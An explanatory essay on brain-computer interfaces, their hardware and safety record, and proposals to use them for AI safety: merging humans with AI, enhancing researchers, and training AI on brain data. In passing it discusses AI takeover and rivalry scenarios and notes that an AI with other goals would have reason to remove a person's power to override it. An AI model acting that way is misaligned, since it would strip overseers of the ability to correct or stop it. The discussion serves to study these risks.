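# Brain-computer interfaces, new kinds of human understanding, and the risks of advanced AI

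## How brain-computer interfaces work, and three uses proposed for them in AI safety

An advanced AI system might propose a drug, or a plan for running a power grid, for reasons that no human expert can reconstruct. Its supervisors would then have to either take the proposal on trust or refuse it. That weakens oversight, which means people checking what an AI does and being able to correct or stop it. Most proposed remedies change the AI, for instance by training it to explain its reasoning. Some people propose changing the supervisors instead, hoping that devices connected to the brain will let humans grasp ideas now beyond them and so keep humans in charge. Others expect such devices to add little, come too late, or create dangers of their own.

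A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer, stimulates the brain under a computer's control, or both. Specialists disagree about whether the definition should include stimulation. *Brain-Computer Interfaces: Definitions and Principles* (2020) covers only devices that measure the nervous system's activity and turn it into artificial outputs. A 2024 commentary by Jacob Robinson and colleagues, quoted by the trade publisher Neurotech Reports, also includes devices that stimulate the brain based on a computer's calculations. The wider definition suits this subject because putting an idea into someone's head, if possible, would require stimulation. Below, "reading" means recording and decoding brain activity, and "writing" means stimulating the brain to change its activity.

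### From neuron to output and back

A brain-computer interface can read brain activity through electrodes, which detect the small voltage changes that active neurons produce. An electrode close enough to a neuron can pick up its individual pulses, or spikes, while one farther away picks up the combined activity of many cells. Electronics amplify the signal, filter out noise and convert the rest into numbers. A decoder, a program trained on examples, then maps those numbers to what the person is trying to do. To get the examples, researchers record brain activity while the person attempts known movements or words. In a simple decoder for a cursor, each electrode has one weight for horizontal motion and another for vertical motion. The program multiplies the firing rate at each electrode by its weights and adds up the results for each direction to get the cursor's velocity. The person watches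 the cursor and adjusts. *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts this feedback as a separate stage of the system, after acquisition, decoding and device control.

Speech interfaces work the same way, but speech is harder to decode. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes a 68-year-old Michigan woman whose motor neuron disease makes her speech very hard to understand. A surgeon implanted a Paradromics device with more than 400 electrodes in the region of her brain that controls speaking. When she tries to make a "p" sound, her motor cortex still produces the command, though her mouth cannot carry it out. Software identifies the sounds and assembles them into words and sentences, which a computer reads aloud. The device has also picked up words that she only imagined saying. Even then, according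 to her surgeon, the signal comes from the motor cortex just before it would send commands to the muscles. The decoder recovers the sounds of a sentence without access to her reasons for saying it.

To write to the nervous system, a computer chooses a pattern of pulses, an electrode delivers the current, and nearby neurons change their firing. The most widely used example is the cochlear implant, which turns sound into signals on the auditory nerve. The Royal Society's *iHuman* (2019), a survey of devices that connect to the nervous system, reports that more than 400,000 people had one. Some devices both read and write, such as an epilepsy implant that detects an approaching seizure and delivers a pulse to prevent it.

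The record for writing signals into the cortex itself is short. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people whom researchers followed for two to ten years while implants gave them artificial sensations of touch. Over more than 170 million pulses, 53 sensations continued after the stimulation stopped, most for under ten seconds, and none were painful. The current needed to produce a sensation rose gradually over the years, but the implant still worked in the person followed for ten. The sessions were intermittent and closely monitored, so they are weak evidence about a device that sends signals into the brain all day. The implants also produced only sensations of touch, and writing an idea would be very different.

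### What each type of device can see

A sensor that covers much of the brain tends to record it in less detail, and getting finer detail usually requires surgery. The table follows the comparison by Xu and colleagues, except for the ultrasound figures, which come from *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026).

| Device | Finest detail | Coverage | Surgery |
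|---|---|---|---|
| Scalp electrodes (EEG) | Centimetres | Wide | None |
| Brain-surface electrodes | Millimetres | The outer layer beneath the array | An opening in the skull |
| In-tissue electrodes | 0.01 to 0.1 mm, down to single neurons | A tiny patch | An opening in the skull, then electrodes pushed into the brain |
| Blood-vessel electrodes | Millimetres | Tissue near the vessel | A catheter through a vein in the neck |
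| Functional ultrasound | About 0.1 mm, with a lag of 1 to 2 seconds | Wide, including deep regions | For the best results so far, a window in the skull |

Devices implanted in brain tissue give the clearest signal but cover the smallest share of the brain. Aleph, a company, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of it. Aleph is building a rival technology and has a reason to stress this limit, but the figure is, if anything, too high, because a human brain has some 86 billion neurons and an electrode tip can separate the spikes of only a handful. That is enough to move a cursor, because the relevant activity is concentrated in a known spot, but it may not be enough for reasoning, which draws on many regions at once.

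The surgery has a better safety record than a newcomer might expect, but the record covers very few people. BrainGate, a long-running American trial of in-tissue arrays, recorded 68 device-related adverse events in 14 participants over 12,203 days, or about one event per 180 days with an implant. Xing and colleagues note that six were serious, and that about half of the 68 were skin problems around the incision or the connector on the head. Tissue can also scar in reaction to the electrodes, which can weaken the signal over time, and the decoder then needs recalibration.

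Surface electrodes do not pierce the brain, but they still carry risks. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026) gives an infection risk of about 1 to 3% for electrodes under the brain's outer membrane, a risk of bleeding with symptoms of up to 4%, and lasting damage in fewer than 1% of cases. Xing and colleagues find that the long-term risks are different from those of electrodes that pierce the brain, and not necessarily lower. They also caution that experience with surface grids in epilepsy patients does not fully apply to a device that someone keeps for years.

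Electrodes can reach the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Synchron, a company in New York, makes a mesh tube that surgeons thread through the jugular vein to a spot beside the motor cortex. It carries 16 electrodes, compared with 96 on the BrainGate array, according to *Brain-computer interface: an update for the clinicians*. Four patients went a year with no blocked vessel and only mild side effects, but they needed anti-clotting drugs, and the tube is hard to remove. In November 2026 Synchron confirmed that it had paused trials of its second version. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) attributed the pause to a fault in the cable that carries signals away from the implant. The company said it had found no safety problem.

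Ultrasound attracts investors because it might one day need no surgery. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, has raised $252 million for it, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). The sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, which reveals neural activity because blood flow rises where neurons are active. Xu and colleagues rate the method's timing in milliseconds, but that seems too fast because blood flow takes a second or two to respond, regardless of the scanner's speed. Bone also obstructs ultrasound, so researchers have decoded monkeys' intended movements through a window cut in the skull. In June 2026 Aleph published a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through intact bone. This is a real advance in imaging anatomy, but it does not yet decode brain activity.

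Focused ultrasound can also write to the brain. Zhang cites a warning from a 2025 study of four squirrel monkeys, in which repeated long sessions left degenerating neurons even though the exposure was within accepted safety levels. Ultrasound imaging uses far briefer pulses, so the finding applies much more to writing than to reading. Nobody has yet combined ultrasonic reading and writing in a working system, in animals or in people.

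### Restoring a function and enhancing one

Nearly everything above comes from medicine. In October 2026, Infobae counted about a hundred people worldwide who had received an implanted BCI in a clinical trial. These trials aim to help people with paralysis or severe speech loss act and communicate. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has now implanted its device in more than 30 people. In November, US regulators cleared it to begin the first American "pivotal" trial of such a device, the kind of study that precedes approval for sale. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, as Engadget reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026).

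Enhancement means raising a healthy person's mental abilities above what they would otherwise be. Success at restoring a function is weak evidence that enhancement will work. The Michigan woman could already form sentences, and her implant gave her a new way to express them. A healthy researcher can already speak and type, and wants a device that improves their thinking. The risks of brain surgery are also easier to justify for someone who cannot speak than for someone healthy.

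Direct evidence on enhancement comes mostly from devices worn on the head. In one experiment described by the Royal Society, ten US Air Force personnel who received a weak current through the scalp did about 30% better at handling four computer tasks at once than those who did not. The group was small, and some scientists worry that a gain on one task may come with a loss on another. The Royal Society found no implants in non-medical use outside research. In its public consultation, people were comfortable with restoring abilities lost to injury or illness but doubtful about boosting healthy memory or concentration. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, see problems of privacy, autonomy and inequality in using implants for enhancement, as well as a more basic question about what sort of beings people ought to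 become.

### Three uses in AI safety

In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long distinguished three ways BCIs might matter for advanced AI, crediting the distinction to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. The first is enhancement, in which people with sharper minds or new senses might do better research on AI safety or supervise AI better. The second is a merge, which joins a person and an AI so closely that they think or act as one, though its advocates mean different things by it. The third leaves human abilities unchanged and uses brain recordings as data for alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Borg and Sandberg had in mind data about human values, and Long widened the category to include other ways of training an AI on brain signals.

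These uses need very different hardware. Long assumed that enhancement and merging would require both reading from and writing to the brain, and probably breakthroughs in implants. Collecting data for alignment would require only reading, and might be possible with devices that don't require surgery. Requiring both is a little too strict for enhancement, since the Air Force experiment only wrote to the brain. The requirement fits a merge better, because information has to pass in both directions.

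The three uses also differ in who would understand more. Enhancement, if it worked, would improve the human supervisor's understanding. With brain data, the AI would learn about people, but people may not understand the AI any better. A merge is harder to classify, because the joined system might understand something that its human part does not.

### What counts as understanding

The wish to join human and machine thinking is older than the current implants. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, hoped that brains and computers would soon be "coupled together very tightly". He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and making figures comparable. Computers would take over that work, while people set the goals and judged the results. Licklider expected this arrangement to be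 temporary, since machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and he allowed that it could last 10 years or 500. Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out a programme for raising people's ability to handle complex problems through tools, language, methods and training. His example was an architect working at a computer screen, without an implant. Engelbart also held that the mind learns in small steps, each resting on earlier ones, which would make it difficult to install an idea all at once.

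Engelbart lists better comprehension and better solutions as separate things augmentation should deliver, and a person can have a better solution without better comprehension. Suppose an AI correctly tells an engineer that a footbridge will start to sway dangerously in a wind of 60 kilometres an hour. The engineer can close the bridge whenever the wind reaches that speed without knowing why it sways. An engineer who understands the cause can also predict what a stiffer deck would change, explain the swaying to a colleague, notice that the AI has entered the wrong weight for the handrails, and see that a tall chimney across the river has the same problem.

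As a working test, a person understands an idea to the extent that they can use it to make predictions, explain it, notice errors in it and apply it to a new case. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. Explanation is the easiest to fake, because people can recite what they have heard. Noticing errors matters most for oversight, because a supervisor who can only repeat an AI's account will also repeat its mistakes.

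The AI under supervision must not supply the answers to the test, or the result will measure the AI. An examiner can easily prevent this when the person uses a screen and keyboard, by switching the computer off. If the person has merged with the AI, switching it off might remove part of what advocates of merging would call the person's own mind.

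## The case for merging people with AI so that both share one understanding

Advocates of a merge think that keeping people and AI separate is more dangerous than joining them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made the strongest case for this in November 2025, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He started from the hopeful assumption that the first very powerful AI systems will care about people, or about every being that can feel. He said things might then go well for quite some time, but political arrangements are eventually replaced, and he wanted an answer for the long run.

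### From reports to shared understanding

Suppose every person has an AI that does their bidding. It earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and occasionally writes a short report, and they tell it to keep going. Sutskever objected that this person "is no longer a participant", which he called a precarious place to be. His solution is for people to become part AI through "some kind of Neuralink++", meaning a far more capable successor to today's implants. The AI's understanding would pass to the person "wholesale", so they would be fully involved in whatever situation the AI was in. Sutskever said twice, without giving a reason, that he did not like this solution, but he still thought it was the answer.

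Suppose a town's AI negotiates a water contract and reports that it accepted a longer term in return for a lower price. The mayor can approve the contract on that basis, but the report leaves out which other offers the AI turned down and how it judged the risk of a drought in the twelfth year. If she asks, she gets another report. After some years of this, she could not take over the negotiation if she had to. With Sutskever's device, she would know the offers and the risks as well as the AI does, and could object before it signed.

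The argument has five premises. The question in brackets after each one is the later section that tests it.

1. A person who only receives reports from an AI does not really direct it, and so is in a precarious position. (*Would understanding an AI be enough to control it?*)
2. The AI will understand things that the person cannot learn through ordinary study and explanation. (*Are there ideas that people cannot grasp with the brains they have?*)
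3. Faster or fuller reports on a screen would not close the gap. (*Is the speed of the connection what limits human thought?*)
4. A device could pass the AI's understanding into the person's brain. (*Could a concept be written directly into a brain?*)
5. A person who has that understanding takes part again and can steer what happens. (*Would understanding an AI be enough to control it?*)

If all five hold, people who want to remain participants have a strong reason to merge with their AIs. Sutskever did not say that ordinary explanation and better reports would both fail, but the argument depends on it, because otherwise a patient tutor could give people the same understanding without an implant.

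Depending on doctors, lawyers and elected representatives whose work most people do not understand works partly because other people do understand it. A second surgeon can review the first one's operation, and a judge can catch a lawyer's mistake. If only AIs understand what AIs do, that human check disappears, so these arrangements do not refute the claim that relying on reports is precarious. This supports Sutskever's proposal only in part, because a society could restore the check by connecting a few thousand inspectors to AIs while everyone else went on reading reports.

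### Musk's third layer

Sutskever assumed that the AI was already on people's side, but Elon Musk wants a merge partly in case it is not. *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reports that Musk planned to step up production of Neuralink's implants so that humans could keep pace with superintelligent AI that might go wrong. (A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.) Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's effort to build superintelligence, wants to delay having children until an implant can raise the children's intelligence.

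Tim Urban's long 2017 essay on Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, is the fullest account of Musk's thinking. Urban begins with the history of language, writing, printing and the internet. Each let people share more of what they had learned, so each generation could start where the last one stopped. Urban's example is that Einstein would not have invented the bow and arrow if he had grown up alone in the woods. A direct connection between brains and AI would continue that history.

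Musk's central idea is that the brain already has two layers that feel like one person. The limbic system handles drives and emotions, and the cortex does most of what people call thinking. Someone who needs lunch says "I'm hungry" rather than attributing the hunger to a part of the brain. Musk expects an AI to become a third layer that feels just as much like the self. If it solved a problem, the person would feel that they had solved it, and if it disagreed with them, they would feel in two minds. Urban struggled with this idea because he kept picturing an AI that talked inside his head, until he concluded that the AI would be him.

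*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer niplav, identifies a weakness in comparing a human merged with AI to the cortex and limbic system. Unlike the limbic system, a badly aligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals with better planning than the cortex. The cortex and limbic system also evolved together in one body, so the fact that they work well together is poor evidence about a machine that joins them later.

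Merging could also make people feel they understand something when they don't. The engineer with the swaying footbridge might feel sure of the AI's warning, and believe the insight was her own, without being able to explain it or notice a mistake in it. She would have gained very little by the working test of understanding, and she might check the idea less carefully than she would check a stranger's advice. Musk's third layer could therefore weaken oversight unless it conveyed the AI's reasons along with its conclusions. Sutskever's version avoids this problem because it requires sharing the understanding itself, but that is much harder to do.

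### Rivalry, speed and competition

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that if two species both want to dominate the planet and only one can, they will come into conflict. He thought it would be better to have one team whose members care about each other, and he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, humans might fade away after serving as a "biological bootloader" for AI, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.

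Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, replied that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring people with them. An AI that wanted to dominate would have little reason to share power, and one that didn't would not be a rival. The argument for merging works better if people merge early, before any separate AI is strong enough to compete with them, because preventing a rival from arising is easier than persuading one to share power.

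Altman also claimed that the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines shape what they think. He added that no one person understood the algorithms behind this anymore. If that counts as merging, people can merge with a technology while understanding it less and less, and "merging" no longer describes what Sutskever wants.

His recent proposals point towards a different remedy. In November 2026 Altman rejected a gradual handover of control to AI, saying "I don't want to be a Labrador", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. That month he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Sutskever had also said it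 would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he was unsure how. An effective cap would weaken the case for a merge, because it would stop the gap between people and AI from growing. By contrast, *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that society will go ahead with AI despite the risks, and that people will struggle to keep a collective grasp on the world unless humans and machines fuse faster.

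Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientist who popularised the idea that technology will soon let people exceed their biological limits, mainly wants to speed up people's access to AI. He thinks phones and other external devices slow it down, and wants to merge the smartphone with the brain. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian start-up. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes the company's plan for users to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, which magnetic coils in a cap would then use to read or stimulate neurons. So far the company has done early laboratory work, including some experiments on mice, and has shown visitors a cap that does not work. Even a working version would only give users the phone's answers sooner, and they would not necessarily understand them.

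The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, who spent years building AI, told the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2026 that people will merge with AI because their colleagues do. He predicted that after a co-worker gets an implant, others will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, and then give in. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said, in a passage that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted from Politico. His prediction about what people will buy gives no reason to think they will understand AI better, since employers might reward implants that make people faster without improving their judgment. The pressure he describes also makes consent doubtful, because a worker who must choose between an implant and unemployment is not choosing freely.

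Phoenix supports his prediction by comparing the merge to an event about two billion years ago, according to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-written summary of the talk. One cell took in another, and the guest became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. He argued that an AI that stays separate becomes a replacement for people. TED's page for the talk, Phoenix's *Why humans should merge with AI*, quotes his advice to "eat the AI", which makes humans the host. But humans might turn out to be the guest, and the mitochondrion's ancestor lost most of its genes and the ability to live alone.

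### What Merge Labs has announced

Altman is also trying to build the hardware. Merge Labs came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026 with him as one of six co-founders. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes his role as "in a personal capacity". OpenAI joined Bain Capital and the video game developer Gabe Newell in the $252 million funding round, but The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* could not establish how much of the money came from OpenAI. In May the House Oversight Committee (2026) questioned Altman about possible conflicts of interest between OpenAI and companies in which he holds a stake, citing a proposed deal with the energy company Helion. OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs raises the same question, since Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and a co-founder of Merge Labs.

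Merge Labs wants to avoid putting electrodes into brain tissue. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, its founders described their first line of research, which is to get specially designed proteins into neurons. When a neuron is active, the proteins would produce a signal that ultrasound can detect. Because the signal comes directly from the cell, it could avoid the delay of tracking blood flow. The founders also hope to use ultrasound to stimulate neurons.

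They did not explain how the proteins would get there. The most likely route is gene therapy, which delivers genetic instructions to cells so that they make the protein themselves. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* (2025) had already reported that the company was considering combining this with an ultrasound device implanted in the head. Core Memory notes that no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the brain's outer membrane, which would still require opening the skull. According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), the company plans to begin with medical trials and has said publicly that it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

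The announced aims are more modest than Sutskever's. OpenAI presented brain-computer interfaces as a more direct way for people to express what they want to a computer, and said AI would help by interpreting their intentions from noisy signals. This requires information to leave the brain, while Sutskever's argument requires a rich understanding to enter it. Alex Blania, another co-founder, came closer to Sutskever's hope when he told Core Memory that people would need a way to use very capable AI to "understand things better", and that a device to help with this mattered as much as the AI itself. He did not describe how the device would improve anyone's understanding.

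Merge Labs had still not said by October 2026 which medical or commercial uses it planned, Infobae reported. By then it had a rival, Bridge Neurotech, whose founder, Will Biederman, had started the non-profit Forest Neurotech with two of Merge Labs' co-founders, Sumner Norman and Tyson Aflalo. Bridge launched with $13.5 million to build a wearable ultrasound device that reads brain activity without surgery. It will license its ultrasound chips from Butterfly Network, according to *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026). Before the Forest team split, it had used ultrasound to detect brain signals related to hearing in people with head injuries, which is useful for reading the brain but far from sharing a thought with a machine.

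OpenAI's start-up fund has also backed Coherence Neuro, whose implant would detect brain tumours and slow their growth with electrical pulses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI quiere probar implantes cerebrales que puedan detectar y tratar el cáncer* (2026), surgeons in Melbourne placed it in three patients for about 30 minutes each during tumour operations. Coherence's chief executive said that OpenAI would have no access to the brain data. The investment shows OpenAI's interest in the field, but a cancer treatment does not bring people closer to merging with AI.

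### What would join with what?

Altman said a merge might mean electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* reasonably objects that befriending an AI is not merging with it. Vance's *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, defines the merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and treats Noland Arbaugh as an early case. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. It has changed his life by reading signals from his motor cortex so that he can move a cursor and play video games and chess, but he still chooses his own chess moves.

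niplav looked for a clear account of how a merge would work, or how it would make AI safer, but found none. niplav then tried to write one, and distinguished three things that a human brain might feed into an AI.

The AI could learn human values from a connected person's brain. It would show the person several possible outcomes, read how desirable each one seemed to them, and look for ways to bring about the outcomes that scored highest. A more ambitious version would connect the AI directly to the place where the brain stores its goals. niplav doubts that such a place exists in usable form, because people do not clearly separate what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. A person may also rate an outcome highly because they have misunderstood it, and reading their approval faster would still pass the mistake on to the AI.

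An AI could use human thinking as one of its parts. Designers would identify the part of the AI most likely to go wrong and have people with implants do that part's job. niplav's example is long-term planning. Humans would decide what the AI should work towards, and the AI would handle only the next few steps. This is the most concrete of the proposals, and it would give people real work to do. But they would have to plan well for a system whose short-term moves they might not understand, and nobody has shown how to divide a modern AI into parts that a brain could replace.

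Or the AI could take in human decisions, either by letting the person override what it was about to do or by drawing its choices directly from the person's brain. An off switch already works somewhat like this and has the same weakness, since an AI with other goals would have a reason to remove the person's power to interfere. Whether it could is part of the later question about control.

In all three cases, information flows from the human to the AI. The AI might learn what people want, or obey them more quickly, without people understanding it any better. In Sutskever's proposal, information flows from the AI to the human. This partly answers niplav's complaint, because Sutskever specifies what should be transferred and why that would matter. He does not specify a mechanism or say who decides when the person and the AI understand a situation equally well and still disagree. A mayor could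 know everything her AI knew and still have no power to stop it from signing a document.

niplav also suspected that most talk of merging comes down to faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate outcomes, make plans and overrule an AI. For a merge to be more than a better keyboard, it has to give people something that they could not get through their eyes and ears however long they took. The transfer of understanding would qualify if some ideas really are out of reach by ordinary means.

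### Would the merged being still be you?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raised a different worry, that the being who comes out of a radical merge with AI might not be the person who went in. If so, the original person would have died, and someone else would have their memories. Schneider did not claim to know that this would happen. But philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and she thought it unwise to risk one's life on any of their theories.

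Her main target was the view of Kurzweil and many other enthusiasts that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does. One difficulty is that if a machine made two perfect copies of someone's pattern, both would have an equal claim to be that person, yet one person cannot be two people. Another is that enhancement is meant to alter the pattern, so anyone who holds this view has to say how much alteration a person can survive, and there is no agreed way to draw that line. Asking the merged being would not help, because it would remember the original person's childhood and sincerely report being that person, whether or not it was. Urban's conviction that the AI "would be me" is limited as evidence for the same reason.

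The best reply is that a merge can add to a brain without replacing any of it, so the same living organ would carry on with its memories and attachments in place. People already survive enormous mental changes. A woman of forty knows and wants things that she could not have imagined at four, yet nobody thinks the child died. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, which can be partial, rather than strict identity. On that view, a person considering a merge can ask how much of what she cares about would carry over, instead of treating survival as all or nothing.

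This reply is convincing for a small addition, such as a better memory for names. It is weaker for the merge that Sutskever described, because a powerful AI might know far more than its human partner. If she gained all that knowledge at once, her first forty years could become a minor part of what she remembered and reasoned from. Gradual change would help, because she could absorb each addition before accepting the next.

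Whether the merged beings are still the people who agreed to merge also affects who ends up in charge. If they are not, humans have handed control to their successors. Some people might accept that. Altman wrote that humans will be the first species to "design our own descendants", and parents do not usually regard leaving an inheritance as a defeat. But a merge is attractive for oversight because it is supposed to let the people now living keep a say in what happens, and handing control to successors would not do that.

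A trial could make the question less abstract. Someone would connect to the AI for an hour, make some decisions with it, disconnect, and then say whether she stood by them and why. If she could still explain them, that would be good evidence that she had understood them and that they were in some sense hers. If she lost that understanding when she disconnected, she would again have to rely on reports, this time from her merged self.

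## The case for smarter researchers and for training AI on brain data

Robert Long distinguished three uses of brain-computer interfaces, two of which, enhancement and brain data, do not require merging people with AI. Advocates of enhancement hope it will make researchers smart enough to solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### Making people clever enough to solve alignment

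Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that researchers cannot yet tell a real solution to alignment from one that only feels convincing, just as alchemists could not when they tried to turn lead into gold. People could learn from the alchemists' mistakes, but a mistake about a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. They suggest that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and expect a plan to work only when it would.

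Yudkowsky and Soares reject asking an AI to solve alignment because they think an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and people could not check its answer. Smarter humans would be safer because they come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and the same basic emotions as everyone else. This argument is more plausible for small improvements in intelligence than for large ones. beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, regards people with IQs of 300 or more as effectively a successor species.

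Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, so exceptional intelligence does not guarantee the judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Their argument depends on there being a level of intelligence above Newton's that does guarantee it.

Their plan depends on shutting down frontier AI development first, rather than on using enhancement to win a race, because smarter researchers would need years or decades. They also put their hopes in biotechnology rather than implants, and they are unsure that it would work.

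### Where brain interfaces rank

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, compares ways to greatly increase human intelligence. He advocates genetic enhancement, and he warns repeatedly that the numbers in his summary table are made up, so the ranking is one person's judgement. He aims for many people with mental ability seven standard deviations above the average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only some 117 billion people have ever lived.

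Benson-Tilsen puts germline engineering first and calls it "the way that will work". This method means making a baby from a cell whose genome has many variants associated with high IQ. He estimates the gain from polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many variants to predict a trait. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variation in IQ, which implies a correlation of about √0.12, or 0.35, between score and IQ. He rounds this down to a third. Raising the score by ten standard deviations should then raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

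That is less than half of his target, so he would also need better scores or parents who were already far above average. The calculation also assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up in combinations no living person has. The main technical obstacle is that nobody fully understands how to give an engineered cell the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and without the right marks an embryo will not develop healthily. The child also cannot consent, and takes decades to grow up. Editing the genes of adults would avoid both problems, but Benson-Tilsen estimates a maximum gain of two or three standard deviations, because an adult's brain has already developed and many of its cells would not receive the edits.

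Brain emulation would mean scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. Engineers could then speed up the simulation, copy it and experiment with changes. Benson-Tilsen considers this riskier than the genetic methods because a partial success might be a major step towards dangerous AI, and the simulated mind might have distorted values. Researchers also know little about processes in neurons that last longer than about five seconds, and he thinks thought depends on them.

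He dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". His basic objection is that programmers do not know what a computer should send to a brain to make it better at hard thinking, and better electrodes would not change that. He has more hope for connecting brain tissue to other brain tissue, for example by wiring together distant areas of one brain, since neurons already organise themselves to use each other's signals. He guesses that a large effect on problem-solving would take more than a million connections, while implants at the time offered fewer than 10,000 and killed more neurons than they recorded. Linking two people might need a hundredth as many connections, so he thinks it is worth trying, although he is unsure that it would help with philosophical problems.

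### Attaching an artificial network to the brain

Nobody would have to know what to send to the brain if a computer could learn it. A speculative proposal, whose authors stress that they are not neuroscientists, would work like this:

1. Surgeons implant electrodes, and a computer records which neurons fire.
2. An artificial neural network trains on the recordings until it can predict what those neurons will do next.
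3. The electrodes write the predictions back into the brain as pulses.
4. The brain and the network keep adjusting to each other. If the network can also use other software, such as a program for rotating four-dimensional shapes, the brain may learn to draw on that as well.
5. Engineers enlarge the network, and more and more of the person's thinking happens in the computer. Eventually the whole mind might move there.

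The authors hope this would be fast enough to keep people competitive with AI for a while. They estimate that an artificial network could do in 0.7 milliseconds what takes the brain up to 70 milliseconds. They base their estimate of the training data it would need on the text used to train GPT-3, about 5 trillion bits. An implant that reads 3,000 neurons ten times a second collects 30,000 bits a second. They conclude that recording would take 17 years, but their figures give a little over five. Even five years would require recording day and night, and the estimate assumes that the activity of a few thousand scattered neurons is as predictable as English prose.

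Good predictions alone would not make anyone smarter. A perfect prediction would give the brain the signal it was about to produce anyway, so the person would reach the same ideas sooner, including the mistaken ones. To improve someone's thinking, the network has to send something the brain would not have produced, so prediction accuracy can no longer be the measure of success. The authors rely on the brain and the network to discover useful signals together. They suggest first testing this on two artificial networks, to find out how many connections one network needs before it can help the other. This is the natural place to begin because the experiment is cheap and needs no surgery.

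They also warn that the most obvious way to reduce the recording time, starting with a network already trained on internet text, might shift the person's ideas and values towards those in the text.

### Three ways to use brain recordings

Long's proposals for training AI on brain data start from the worry that an AI can learn to produce the same sentences as people through an inhuman process. Such an AI might behave well on familiar questions and go wrong on new ones. Long credited the proposals mostly to conversations with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger.

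Long's first idea is to train AI to imitate thought as well as speech. A language model normally learns to predict a person's next words. Developers could train it to predict both the words and part of the brain recording made while the person produced them. They could also give the model the recording as an extra input and train it to predict only the words, though standard training methods do not suit this well.

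Brain recordings could also give an AI richer feedback. In a method called debate, two AIs argue and a person picks the winner, but that choice gives the AIs very little information about why the person was convinced. A recording might show that one argument bored the judge and the other made them uneasy. Researchers would first have to match brain signals to feelings by recording people as they see things that disgust or amuse them and asking what they felt. Brain recordings are supposed to improve on such reports, but a decoder trained on them would carry over their mistakes.

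People mention the last idea, learning human values from the brain, most often, but it is the least developed. Many sets of values could explain the same behaviour, and brain data might rule some of them out. Long found it hard to say more without a better account of how the brain represents values.

He also asked whether brain data would work better than having people rate answers from 1 to 10. A rating scale needs no headset, and cameras and heart monitors are other cheap ways to gauge what people feel. One reader replied that a brain recording might provide scores on fifteen scales at once, such as how funny or gross an answer is, which nobody can do by introspection. But several of the brain areas likely to be involved are deep, and scalp electrodes pick up little of their activity.

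### From proposals to experiments

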